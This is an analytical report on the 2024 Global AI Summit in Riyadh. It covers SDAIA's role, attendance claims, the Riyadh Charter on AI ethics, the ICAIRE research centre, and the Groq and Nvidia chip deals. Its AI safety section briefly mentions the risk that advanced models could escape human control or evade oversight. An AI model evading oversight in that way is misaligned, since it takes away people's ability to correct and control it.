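# The Global AI Summit in Riyadh, September 2024

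## Who held the summit, who came and what was discussed

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, hosted the third Global AI Summit (GAIN) in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, from 10 to 12 September 2024. Its theme was "AI for the good of humanity". Executives, ministers, academics and officials of international organisations discussed what AI can do and how states should govern it. At the summit, SDAIA and its partners announced an AI ethics charter for the Islamic world, a research centre under the auspices of UNESCO, and a series of deals with foreign chip and software companies. Critics say the summit also helped the kingdom's image.

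Most accounts of the summit come from SDAIA's press releases or Saudi newspapers. A useful exception is *A disruption in the international AI landscape?* (2024), a blog post the futurist David Wood wrote in Riyadh on the first evening.

### The host

A royal decree created SDAIA on 30 August 2019. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the prime minister, chairs its board. *Saudi Arabia's landmark Global AI Summit to address harnessing AI* (2024), SDAIA's preview from the eve of the event, tied the summit to the crown prince's ambition of putting the country at the forefront of AI and to Vision 2030, the government's plan to diversify an economy that depends on oil.

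SDAIA makes and enforces rules, promotes the data and AI industry, and develops its own technology. It has enforced the country's data protection law since September 2023, with fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million) per violation, and it wrote the national AI Ethics Principles. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, it encourages innovation and investment in data and AI, and builds and runs the government's data stores and clouds. It oversees state platforms including Nafath, the national sign-in service, and Tawakkalna, an app for public services. It also develops ALLaM, an Arabic large language model, the kind of system that underlies chatbots.

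SDAIA both enforces the rules on personal data and runs state systems that hold it. It wrote the ethics principles and also builds its own AI. At the summit, it was the host, was a party to many of the agreements, and counted the results.

### The series, and a postponement

The first summit was in October 2020, during the pandemic. AIwire (2020) describes a "virtual ceremony" at which SDAIA's president and the head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, announced a partnership. The second summit, in September 2022, drew more than 15,000 participants and 200 speakers, and more than 40 partnerships were signed there, according to *Global AI Summit wraps up in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia*, a notice from the corporate services firm Sovereign Group. By SDAIA's figures, the 2024 summit roughly doubled all three numbers.

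As the third summit closed, SDAIA promised to hold another in 2026. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's AI authority announces details of 2026 GAIN summit* (2025) gave the dates as 15–17 September 2026. On 6 August 2026, less than six weeks before the start, SDAIA moved this fourth summit to 7–9 September 2027. The stated reason, according to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026), was that the summit's international partners had jointly asked for more consultation on the programme because AI was developing so fast.

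Riyadh was also due to host UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics that same week. *UNESCO highlights innovation topics* (2026), published in late August by UNA, the news agency union of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, gave the dates as 14–17 September and listed SDAIA as a co-organiser. SDAIA did not mention the forum in its explanation for the postponement.

### How many people came

Attendance forecasts differed. Arab News' *Third edition of Global AI Summit launches in Riyadh* (2024) forecast more than 20,000 people in person and an estimated 25 million online, while SDAIA's *GAIN Summit 2024 opens its doors* (2024) forecast over 32,000 delegates. The larger number appears to be a count of registrations. Ibrahim's *رئيس "سدايا": قمة الذكاء الاصطناعي تضم 70 اتفاقية محلية ودولية* (2024) reported that SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, told a press conference two days before the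 opening that 32,000 people had registered.

Afterwards, SDAIA's *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action to Guarantee AI Innovation* (2024) claimed more than 30,000 delegates and 3.7 million views of the live stream. If the registration figure was close to final, more than 90% of registrants attended. That would be a high rate for a conference, but late registrations or counting the same visitors again each day could also explain the delegate total. SDAIA did not say in the release how it counted delegates, and there seems to be no independent count.

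The online figure of 3.7 million counts stream views, so one person who opened the stream on all three days would add at least three. Even if every view came from a different person, the online audience would be about 15% of the 25 million forecast.

Wood wrote that organisers expected over 32,000 attendees. The Millennium Project's *David Wood and Puruesh Chaudhary at the GAIN Summit in Riyadh* (2024), which summarises his posts, reports this forecast as the actual attendance.

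### The guests

SDAIA's *Global AI Summit (GAIN) announces headline speakers* (2024), published eight days before the opening, listed speakers for the summit. There is good evidence that some of them attended. Antony Cook, deputy general counsel at Microsoft, gave the keynote on the second day. Wood saw Jonathan Ross, chief executive of the American chip company Groq, on stage with the head of Aramco Digital, the technology arm of the state oil company. He also heard Andrew Feldman of Cerebras, another chip company, and Marc Raibert, founder of the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

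There is less evidence for two of the biggest names, Cristiano Amon, head of the chip designer Qualcomm, and Julie Sweet, head of the consultancy Accenture. SDAIA announced both and Wood lists both as speakers, but neither his posts nor SDAIA's daily releases describe anything they said.

Salim Al-Malik is the clearest case of an international official who attended. He is director-general of ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO, which has 53 member states. ICESCO (2024) reports that he attended the opening ceremony. ICESCO's *At the Global AI Summit* (2024) reports that he announced the Riyadh Charter, the ethics document ICESCO had drawn up with SDAIA.

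It is less clear who attended from UNESCO. Al Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center* reports that Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, signed the agreement on the research centre during the first day, but does not specify whether she did so in Riyadh. SDAIA's *Announcement of ICAIRE's Classification as a UNESCO Category 2 Center* (2024) mentions unnamed UNESCO representatives at a session on ethical standards. Fashion Value Chain's copy of it, *Announcement of ICAIRE's Classification as a UNESCO Category 2 Center* (2024), includes what appears to be a photo caption naming Gabriela Ramos, then an assistant director-general, which is only weak evidence that she attended.

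SDAIA's list included Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, but neither SDAIA's daily releases nor Wood's posts record an appearance by him. SDAIA had also promised a consultation on AI governance with the UN and ICESCO as part of the summit. The organisers had already held a meeting with the UN's advisory body on AI in Riyadh in May 2024 (ICESCO, 2024). The outside speakers at ICESCO's governance session on the summit's first day came from the consultancy Oxford Insights, an Omani university and a Paris engineering school.

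Other governments sent representatives. iGA (2024), Bahrain's e-government authority, confirms that its chief executive represented the country by invitation. Before the opening, GZERO Media's *Saudi Arabia plays host to AI world* noted that, judging by the summit's website, the governments of the two leading AI powers, the US and China, were not attending in an official capacity. Some of their diplomats may still have attended, since ICESCO mentions ambassadors to the kingdom at the opening without naming their countries.

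Many American and Chinese companies attended, and Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei were official partners. Winter-Levy's *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy* describes firms from both countries pitching products in the same hall. But the rivalry between the two countries hardly came up on stage, according to *GAIN Summit Highlights* (2024), a note by the advisory firm DGA Group, which found "strikingly few mentions" of either country in the programme.

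### The three days

The organisers arranged the talks under the slogan "Now, Next, Never". "Now" covered how companies and governments use AI today, "Next" covered where the technology is heading, and "Never" covered futures to avoid. About 150 sessions ran on four parallel stages.

The first day began with a show. Dancers with neon lights acted out the arrival of narrow AI, then of AI as general as human intelligence, and then of superintelligence, which took the form of an avatar and befriended a boy. The boy sang John Lennon's "Imagine", and Wood, hearing a song that asks listeners to imagine no heaven and no possessions, could hardly believe it given the location. (Winter-Levy places what seems to be the same show on the final morning; perhaps the organisers staged it twice.)

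Alghamdi then gave the opening speech. He called for "human-centered" AI, said he remained optimistic despite the challenges, and proposed unity as the solution, saying, "We can navigate the AI-driven world through collaboration." Much of the rest of the speech, as Arab News reported it, was about SDAIA's own products. He praised ALLaM and pointed to SauTech, a speech-to-text tool from the 2022 summit that the justice ministry had since used to transcribe thousands of hours of online court hearings.

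The agenda that day included bias, the tendency of an AI model to treat groups of people unequally, often because of its training data. OGN News' *Tech giants and global organisations unite at GAIN Summit* (2024) reports that the summit addressed bias but gives no speaker or argument. A 90-minute round table about chatbots that confidently state falsehoods is better documented. Wood enjoyed its open disagreements over what language models can and cannot do. Amr Awadallah of the company Vectara predicted there that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2028, partly because models that look up documents before answering were making fewer and fewer false statements.

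Wood thought this was an exception. He complained that many other speakers assumed little would change soon. Several of the governance talks disappointed him because they were repetitive and showed little awareness of the catastrophic harm that mishandled AI could do. He wrote this on the evening of the first day, before the main governance sessions the next morning.

Cook opened that second day with a talk on principles for responsible AI and access to AI. A round table followed on who should have a say in governance, and its speakers included Priya Nagpurkar of IBM Research and Alan Qi of Huawei Cloud. SDAIA's *Global Dialogue on AI-Led Innovation, Governance, and Impact on Humanity* (2024) reports that the panel discussed the importance of a global governance code, urged wider access to networks and AI services, and called for clear transparency policies. The report does not describe what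 such a code would contain or who would enforce it, and it records no disagreement between the American and the Chinese company.

The discussion of work is better documented, because Wood wrote it up in detail. In a session on reskilling, Ana Kreacic of the consultancy Oliver Wyman presented figures on people who worry about what AI will do to their job security:

| | Worldwide | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
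| Younger generation | about 70% | 69% |
| Older workers | 40% | 59% |

The panel tried to calm those fears. Its members argued that AI could tailor training to each employee, and a director at the Saudi telecoms company stc said its staff had been wary of "digital co-workers" until they saw how well these handled routine tasks. Speakers in this and other sessions seemed to agree that creativity, critical thinking, emotional intelligence and strategic planning would stay with humans.

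Wood (2024), in *Are fears of technological unemployment misdirected?*, did not believe it. He argued that AI was already making progress on every item on that list, so workers should worry less about reskilling than about whether their country's politics would share out the gains from automation. At least one speaker, Richard Benjamins, who co-heads an AI company, made a similar point. In a panel on the third day, he expected many new jobs to replace the lost ones but said that the real issue was the distribution of wealth (Arab News, *AI can affect job market positively, say experts at Global AI Summit*).

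SDAIA names healthcare and sport as focuses of the second day but doesn't report what speakers said about healthcare. A sponsored article on CNN gives a few session titles from other parts of the programme, such as "Keeping the Lights On", about energy efficiency.

The final day started with explainable AI, methods that help people understand why a model made a particular prediction. The speakers came from the Alan Turing Institute, the British national centre for AI research, and from the companies Thales and Cognizant. Sessions on education followed, including one on the gap between universities and industry. Students from 25 countries, who had spent the week competing in an AI olympiad, came on stage, according to SDAIA's *Global AI Summit 2024 continued to transform data and AI landscape* (2024).

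### Agreements and launches

Between talks, participants signed agreements, most visibly memoranda of understanding (MoUs). An MoU is a signed statement that two parties intend to work together, and it usually creates no binding duties and commits no money. The wording tends to be tentative. On the first day, for example, Aramco signed MoUs with three chip companies "to explore collaboration". Some MoUs lead to contracts, but others lead to nothing.

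Before the summit, its organiser, SDAIA, forecast more than 70 agreements and MoUs and more than 25 launches. Its closing release reported more than 80 agreements and MoUs and more than 25 launches. These are SDAIA's own counts, and the release names only some of the items included. It also counts agreements and MoUs together, so the total doesn't show how many were binding.

Not all of the agreements were international. Alghamdi had spoken of "local and international" agreements, and several of those that Arab News listed on the first day were between SDAIA and other Saudi public bodies: the tourism ministry, Qassim University, and the commission that promotes virtue and prevents vice, which wanted help with IT and data management. Adding up the daily reports would not give a reliable total, because the tourism ministry's centre of excellence for AI appears in both Arab News's coverage of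 the first day and SDAIA's release for the third.

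## What the summit produced on AI ethics, safety and governance

The summit's main text on ethics was the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World, a set of principles that ICESCO wrote with SDAIA's help. ICESCO had been working on it for almost two years before the summit, and its member states approved it only five months after the summit. Similarly, UNESCO had already agreed in 2023 to back the research centre. SDAIA also signed an agreement with the OECD and published draft guidelines on deepfakes. The summit seems to have produced nothing on the risks from the most advanced AI models.

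### How ICESCO wrote the charter

In December 2022 ICESCO's Executive Council met in Rabat, adopted an outline for a charter on AI and the metaverse, and told ICESCO to write the full text. The council wanted a framework for using AI in education, science and culture, and planned for the finished charter to need approval from both the council and ICESCO's General Conference. ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a summary for a meeting of education ministers three weeks after the summit, reproduces the council's decision.

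Part of the motive was economic. In a speech quoted in the summary, Al-Malik, ICESCO's director-general, warned that the Islamic world would receive only 2% of the global benefits of AI by 2030. The figure is hard to rely on, because a few pages later the summary describes the same 2% as the Islamic world's contribution to the AI market, and ICESCO describes the estimate as several years out of date.

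ICESCO held two preparatory workshops in September 2023, where experts worked through scenarios for how AI might affect education, science and culture. Al-Malik presented the project at the May 2024 meeting in Riyadh with the UN's advisory body. According to ICESCO, he announced there that the "initial results" would be launched at the September summit.

The launch date was therefore set before the regional consultation, which began in Muscat on 2–3 July with participants from 23 states in Asia and the Middle East. The workshop for Africa and Latin America followed in Rabat on 29–30 August. Al-Malik launched the charter on 11 September, twelve days after the Rabat workshop ended. ICESCO says the workshops shaped the charter, and they may have, but the Rabat participants can't have had much time to change it. ICESCO also thanks SDAIA for helping to finalise the text but doesn't explain what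 SDAIA contributed.

SDAIA's press release on the launch, carried by The Manila Times (2024), described the charter as preparing a "comprehensive framework" for developing AI in line with Islamic values. The member states had not yet approved it. All 53 voted in favour at the Executive Council's next session, in Tunis, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025).

Several accounts date this vote to March 2025, but according to ICESCO (2025) the session opened and closed on 26 February. The mistake probably comes from the Saudi Press Agency, which reported the vote on 2 March. The council also approved other decisions and projects that day, so it can't have spent long on the charter. None of these accounts mentions a vote by the General Conference, which the 2022 decision had also asked for.

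### What the charter contains

The full text is now easy to find, because *The Journal of Social Encounters* reprinted it as ICESCO and SDAIA (2026), *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World*. It takes up nine pages. ICESCO's summary for the education ministers explains how the principles fit together. Some apply to AI systems, some to people and some to institutions, and ICESCO warns against confusing the three. This seems sensible, as it would be odd to ask a piece of software to be wise or a ministry to be explainable. The principles come in four groups:

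- Overarching principles: relevance to what society needs, resilience when conditions change, and "precautionary prudence", which means introducing AI cautiously to avoid unintended harm.
- Principles for design: human dignity, fairness, well-being and solidarity. An example is that marginalised groups should share in the benefits of AI.
- Principles for conduct: wisdom, responsibility, competence and reliability. These are virtues for the people who build and use AI.
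- Principles for governance: human control over AI systems, accountability for their effects, and ways for people to get redress and compensation when AI harms them.

ICESCO presents a further principle, truth and authenticity, as new to AI ethics. It is meant to go beyond transparency (being open about how a system works) and explainability (being able to give reasons for its output). Under this principle, AI should also add to human knowledge and protect the integrity of intellectual work. At the launch, Al-Malik connected the principle to the threat AI poses to human creativity and original research.

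A principle could fill a gap here. A fully documented chatbot could still invent a citation, and a student could openly use it to write a thesis with no original thought in it. But the summary includes no method for checking whether a system meets the standard, and no guidance on what should happen if it doesn't.

In the charter's closing recommendations, ICESCO calls for AI training, digital literacy programmes, a network of research centres, a toolbox for strategic foresight, a yearly conference of ministers, and a consortium of public, private and non-governmental organisations.

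### Whether it improves on earlier charters

Many AI ethics charters already existed in 2022. ICESCO complained that they are billed as universal but ignore local cultures, that they remain abstract because they try to cover every sector, and that they don't distinguish between AI used by public institutions and AI used by companies.

The charter partly answers the complaint about culture. ICESCO's summary refers to the central role of the family, to Islamic identity and to the scientific traditions of the Islamic world. But most of the principles would fit into UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and ICESCO stresses continuity with that text. SDAIA goes further in Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Supports Saudi Arabia’s Leadership in Shaping Global AI Ethics*, which presents the charter as a result of Saudi efforts to promote ethical AI in line with the UNESCO recommendations that 193 countries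 supported. A single charter for 53 countries, from Latin America to Malaysia, also has to leave out many local differences.

ICESCO had a good plan to keep the charter from being too abstract. It meant to cover only the question of when it is ethical to use AI and virtual reality to produce, transmit and share knowledge, which would have made the charter much more focused. The principles in the summary are broader, and dignity and accountability apply just as well to a hospital or a bank. The pages on education are more concrete, with proposals such as personalised lessons and teaching materials on the achievements of Muslim scholars. But these are mostly suggestions for using AI, with few limits on it.

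The charter looks weakest on the difference between public and private uses. ICESCO promised guidelines that would vary with the setting and the type of user, but the summary contains none. Separating systems, people and institutions doesn't help, because a ministry and a company are both institutions. The omission seems significant because a government that uses AI in policing or to decide who gets benefits has powers that a company lacks, and people can't switch to a competitor.

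ICESCO praised the AI ethics documents of Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates for placing their principles within a governance framework that lets people apply them, and it wanted its own charter to do the same. The recommendations don't really achieve this, because a regulator won't learn how to handle a complaint from training and conferences. The principle of redress and compensation, for example, is of little use where no court or regulator can award compensation, and ICESCO acknowledges that the laws of some member states protect individuals poorly against rapid changes in AI.

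### The seven principles of 2025

On 15 December 2025 Al-Malik and Alghamdi, SDAIA's president, signed an agreement to implement the charter. The seven principles named in ICESCO (2025), the announcement of that agreement, differ from those in ICESCO's earlier summary and closely follow SDAIA's own AI Ethics Principles. Integrity and fairness is the first principle in both the agreement and SDAIA's Arabic edition, *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), and the other six also match.

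| Principle in the 2025 agreement | Closest match in ICESCO's 2024 summary of the charter |
|---|---|
| Integrity and fairness | Fairness |
| Privacy and security | None listed, though Al-Malik mentioned privacy at the launch |
| Reliability and safety | Precautionary prudence; reliability, but as a virtue of people |
| Transparency and explainability | Truth and authenticity, which is meant to go further |
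| Accountability and responsibility | Accountability; responsibility |
| Humanity | Human dignity; human control |
| Social and environmental benefits | Well-being; solidarity |

The two lists are compatible, but the one in the agreement leaves out much of what ICESCO presented as distinctive. It does not name truth and authenticity, solidarity, wisdom or compensation for harm. Whoever drafted the announcement may simply have used SDAIA's familiar list. If the list guides the joint projects, though, "implementing the Riyadh Charter" will largely mean spreading a Saudi code to other countries. Mona Hamdy, who teaches applied ethics at Harvard, would welcome that. In *What Islam can contribute to the global AI ethics debate*, she attributes the framework to SDAIA and praises it as an "exportable global framework".

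### Whether the charter binds anyone

The charter is probably not legally binding. The 2022 decision only "calls on" member states to support it once ICESCO's governing bodies have adopted it. Kais Hammami, who heads ICESCO's centre for foresight and AI, described the charter at a conference in Doha as a "common reference" for member states, according to ICESCO (2025). ICESCO does not mention ratification, a duty to report on progress, or a penalty for ignoring the charter in any of its accounts. A separate Riyadh Declaration of December 2024, from the UN's Internet Governance Forum, explicitly states that it is not legally binding, according to the text published by MCIT (2024), the Saudi communications ministry.

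A voluntary charter can still matter if governments and scholars adopt it. In May 2025 Al-Malik presented the charter to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of scholars of Islamic law under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. The abstract of the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* reports that the session "highlighted" the charter as a moral and strategic compass, but according to ICESCO (2025), Al-Malik himself called it a compass in his speech. He was also the session's rapporteur and chaired the committee that drafted its decisions. Senior scholars there praised the charter, and some wanted the academy to include it in its final recommendations and send it to all 57 of the organisation's member states. ICESCO wrote its account during the conference and doesn't report a decision.

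In January 2026 Al-Malik asked member states' education ministries to include the charter's principles in their plans for teaching with AI (ICESCO, 2026). He didn't name any country that had already done so.

### The promises made at the launch

At the launch, Al-Malik said that the charter proposed a committee to monitor AI and advise policymakers, and that ICESCO and SDAIA would train 25,000 young people in AI.

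There is little sign of either. The December 2025 agreement would have been the natural place for both, but ICESCO's announcement of it mentions neither. MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA and ICESCO Partner to Implement Riyadh Charter on AI* (2025) describes plans to develop AI skills and "specialized national capacities", but gives no number of trainees. Six weeks later, Al-Malik told an SDAIA conference on AI skills in Riyadh that building capacity was the key to closing development gaps. ICESCO's report of that speech doesn't mention the 25,000 either. Some training may have happened under another name, but if the programme had reached its target, ICESCO would probably have said so.

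The most concrete follow-up has been the AI Index for the Islamic World, which ICESCO launched in Baku on 8 December 2025 with the Heydar Aliyev Foundation and Azerbaijan's science and education ministry (ICESCO (2025)). SDAIA's spokesman, Majid Al-Shehri, said at the launch that the index would turn the charter's principles into measurable indicators, according to Leaders MENA's *Riyadh Charter Launches Islamic World AI Readiness Index*.

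ICESCO describes the index more modestly, as a way to measure trends in AI development and assess how ready each country is. If the index gives most weight to infrastructure, skills and government strategies, a country could score well while using AI in ways that violate the charter. To measure whether countries follow the charter's principles, the index would need indicators such as whether people harmed by AI have received compensation.

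### The research centre

The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), based in Riyadh, is the other ethics project that SDAIA promoted at the summit. UNESCO granted it Category 2 centre status in November 2023, and the agreement that put this into effect was signed at the summit.

A Category 2 centre works under UNESCO's auspices but is legally separate from it, and the host government normally pays for it. The status gives a centre UNESCO's endorsement and useful contacts but doesn't make it a UN agency. This distinction is easy to miss in Saudi coverage. Okaz, for example, counts UNESCO's approval of ICAIRE as an "international" centre among the country's achievements in AI ethics.

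ICAIRE also has close ties to SDAIA. In August 2024, its director, Abdulrahman Habib, was SDAIA's deputy chief strategy officer. With this leadership, the centre can probably get the attention of Saudi policymakers, but it would be in an awkward position if its research found fault with SDAIA's own systems.

The Saudi cabinet has since approved ICAIRE's statute. Al-Shehri described the centre in Baku as a key platform for ethical dialogue, research and training, but Leaders MENA's report of the speech names no study or course.

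UNESCO's choice of Riyadh for its fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI was another sign of its relationship with Saudi Arabia. The United Nations' *4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) schedules a session for the afternoon of 16 September 2026, but this doesn't show that the forum took place.

### AI incidents and deepfakes

SDAIA's agreement with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, covered tracking AI incidents in Arabic. The OECD already ran a monitor that collects news reports of AI causing or nearly causing harm. A monitor that relies on English-language news will miss failures that only Arabic media cover, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in Arabic but not in English. Tracking these incidents could be more useful than another list of principles, because regulators need to know what is going wrong. However, it helps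 only after an incident has happened, and only if journalists notice it.

The guidelines on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) were a draft. Such guidelines can describe good practice for developers and the public, but they don't create an offence or a right to compensation, so existing law matters more to anyone harmed by a deepfake.

### AI safety

Researchers often use "AI safety" more narrowly, to mean preventing the most advanced AI models from causing severe harm. They worry, for example, that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or that people could lose control of it. The summit seems to have produced no commitments on testing such models, on how much risk is acceptable, or on loss of control.

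The charter's principles of human control and precautionary prudence come closest to addressing advanced AI. They could in theory support strict rules, but ICESCO's summary doesn't mention advanced models or specify a test, and its examples of harm are mostly about exclusion and bias. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which ICESCO named as an inspiration, do include warnings about catastrophic risks and about AI systems that improve themselves.

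The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which Alghamdi attended, was a recent example of what a summit can do. There, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit in the series, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks from its models and define the threshold at which a risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that threshold.

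These commitments were voluntary too, and each company could choose its own thresholds. But they had named signatories and a deadline, so outsiders could check whether a company had published its framework, while the charter allows no similar check.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the charter is for governments and covers all kinds of AI, while the Seoul commitments were for the companies that build the most advanced models. SDAIA's ALLaM was probably not powerful enough for those commitments to matter much. Still, two Abu Dhabi organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, signed in Seoul, and no Saudi organisation did. Huawei, an official partner of the Riyadh summit, had not signed either, so persuading it to sign would have been an achievement.

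The Saudi government had already joined 26 other countries and the EU in backing a ministerial statement in Seoul that discussed severe risks from advanced AI, including the possibility that a model could evade human oversight. Four months later, it hosted chip companies, cloud providers and ministers in Riyadh, but doesn't appear to have asked them to do anything about those risks.

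## The chip, data centre and language model deals

The largest commercial announcements at the summit were about the chips, data centres and language models Saudi Arabia needs to run its own AI. Very few of the more than 80 agreements and MoUs that SDAIA counted had a public price. Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, gave a rough price in an interview for the company's deal with Aramco Digital. SDAIA and Nvidia gave no price for their plan.

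Forbes reported earlier in 2024 that some start-ups had not received the funding promised to them under the kingdom's AI plans, according to Semafor's report from the summit, *US closer to green lighting Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia* (2024).

### Groq's data centre

Training a language model means adjusting it on huge amounts of text. Inference means running the finished model to answer people's requests, so a data centre for inference runs chatbots and other applications but doesn't train new models. Groq designs its chip, the language processing unit (LPU), for inference. According to The Decoder's *Oil giant builds world's largest AI inference center in Saudi Arabia*, LPUs could replace Nvidia's chips for inference but not for training.

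On the summit's last day, Aramco Digital and Groq announced that they would build the world's largest data centre for inference. The two companies had already signed a memorandum of understanding at LEAP, a Saudi technology fair, according to Groq (2024). Aramco would pay for the centre and Groq would run it. Jonathan Ross, Groq's chief executive, said that it would start with 19,000 of Groq's LPU chips by the end of 2024 and might grow to 200,000. He put the cost "in the order of nine figures", or between $100 million and $1 billion, according to The Star's *Chip startup Groq backs Saudi AI ambitions* (2024). It isn't clear whether that included the expansion to 200,000 chips.

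The published capacity figures seem to contradict each other. They count tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. Groq's release gave daily totals, while Saudi Gazette's *Aramco Digital, Groq Partner to build world's largest AI Inferencing Data Center* (2024) gave a figure in tokens per second. Arab News' *AI to transform workspace with new model* reported a plan for "25 million tokens" by the end of March 2025, with no unit of time. Data Center Dynamics, summarising that report, added that 20% of the 25 million was ready to deploy in 2024.

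| | End of 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | billions a day | hundreds of billions a day |
| Saudi Gazette | 5.28 million a second (about 456 billion a day) | 53 million a second (about 4.6 trillion a day) |
| Arab News | 5 million (20% of 25 million) | 25 million by the end of March |

The 25 million must be a rate in tokens per second. If it were a total, a single LPU could produce it in about 13 hours at the 544 tokens per second that Arab News quotes for Groq's hardware. A rate also fits well with the other figures. A fifth of 25 million is 5 million a second, close to the 5.28 million that Saudi Gazette reported for the same date, and 53 million would be the target for later in 2025.

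Groq's daily totals are harder to reconcile with the per-second figures, because 5.28 million tokens a second is already hundreds of billions a day, which Groq promised only for 2025. My best explanation is that someone worked out the per-second figures from the number of chips, as theoretical maximums, while the daily totals may be Groq's forecasts of how much customers would use. The per-second figures imply a similar speed for each chip: 5.28 million divided by 19,000 LPUs is 278 tokens per second, and 53 million divided by 200,000 is 265.

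Groq finished the first stage roughly on time. It installed the cluster in Dammam, on the Gulf coast, in December 2024, and in February 2025 Ross announced that 19,000 LPUs were running there, according to Middle East AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025). By then the centre was billed as the largest in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, rather than the largest in the world.

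Groq's *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025) announced a larger sum, a $1.5 billion commitment from the kingdom, on 10 February 2025, five months after the summit. Groq describes it as a commitment for "expanded delivery" of its infrastructure, which sounds more like a large order than a purchase of shares, though some reports call it an investment. Groq expected to receive the money during 2025 and spend it on expanding the Dammam site, according to The Star's *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia* (2025). Ross had said in September 2024 that he didn't expect US export restrictions to be a problem. The chips did need export licences, which Groq said it had obtained for Dammam.

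In May 2025 the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN, a company that builds AI data centres and develops models. Its chief executive is Tareq Amin, who had announced the Groq partnership when he was head of Aramco Digital. HUMAIN made Groq an official inference provider, and by August Groq's hardware was running two of OpenAI's openly available models in HUMAIN's data centres, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia hosts first regional deployment of OpenAI models through HUMAIN-Groq partnership*.

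In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in a deal that MENA TECH puts at about $20 billion. Ross, Groq's founder, moved to Nvidia along with Groq's president and other staff. The licence is non-exclusive, and Groq continued as an independent company with its own cloud service. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025) compares the deal to Microsoft's earlier one with the start-up Inflection, in which Microsoft paid to use Inflection's models and hired most of its staff.

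Groq, which offered Saudi Arabia an alternative to Nvidia in 2024, now depends on Nvidia for both money and hardware. In June 2026 it confirmed that it was raising $650 million to become mainly a cloud provider for inference, according to Dina (2026), in *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*. In August it closed a $350 million round, with Nvidia among the investors, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half its earlier peak of $6.9 billion (Dina (2026), in *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation*). Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, reports that the engineers accuse the board of withholding billions in proceeds from the Nvidia deal from other shareholders, and that Groq now plans to deploy Nvidia racks built on Groq's own technology.

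### The Nvidia plan and the export licence

SDAIA also wanted chips that could train models, which meant buying from Nvidia. At the summit, SDAIA and Nvidia announced a plan to expand SDAIA's supercomputer in Riyadh to more than 5,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI developers use for training and inference. The expansion was to include Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. MEED's *Saudi Arabia and Nvidia plan a 5,000-GPU platform* (2024) quotes the official statement that the system was "expected to eventually grow" to that size. The statement included no deadline.

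SDAIA could get the chips only if the US approved the sale. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department had extended its controls on advanced AI chips, which were aimed at China, to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia. Officials worried that China could get the chips, or the use of them, through third countries. Since then, sellers have needed a licence to ship such chips to the kingdom, and the Commerce Department decides on each one after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Newsio's *Saudi Arabia expects to get access to Nvidia's high performance chips*, a repost of a CNBC report, dates the requirement to May 2024. That date probably reflects tighter approvals, since Semafor reports that the US curtailed shipments in 2024.

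Semafor reported that a major unofficial topic at the summit was whether the US would allow such sales. People familiar with the matter told the publication that the US was considering letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia, and one of them said the Saudi government expected shipments of the H200, then Nvidia's best available chip. Attendees, including some who worked for SDAIA, said Saudi Arabia was trying to meet US security demands. Nvidia declined to comment, and the Commerce Department said it could not discuss specific licences.

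On the last day of the summit, Abdulrahman Habib, the SDAIA strategy official who also headed ICAIRE, told CNBC he thought the kingdom would get access to the H200 "within the next year."

Habib's forecast was about two months too optimistic. The US authorised chip sales to HUMAIN and to G42 of Abu Dhabi on 19 November 2025, fourteen months after he made it. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows both companies to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which seems to mean 35,000 each. Amin said soon afterwards that a first shipment of Nvidia chips had arrived, according to Saudi Gazette. The GB300 is a Blackwell chip and much better than the H200 that Habib had forecast.

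But the buyer was HUMAIN, which didn't exist when Habib spoke, and the US statement doesn't mention SDAIA. SDAIA's own plan had by then shrunk slightly, from "over 5,000" GPUs to "up to 5,000" in Nvidia (2025), an announcement from President Trump's visit to Riyadh that May. According to the same announcement, HUMAIN was to get 18,000 GB300s in a first phase and several hundred thousand GPUs over five years. The approval for HUMAIN doesn't show that SDAIA has received any of its own chips.

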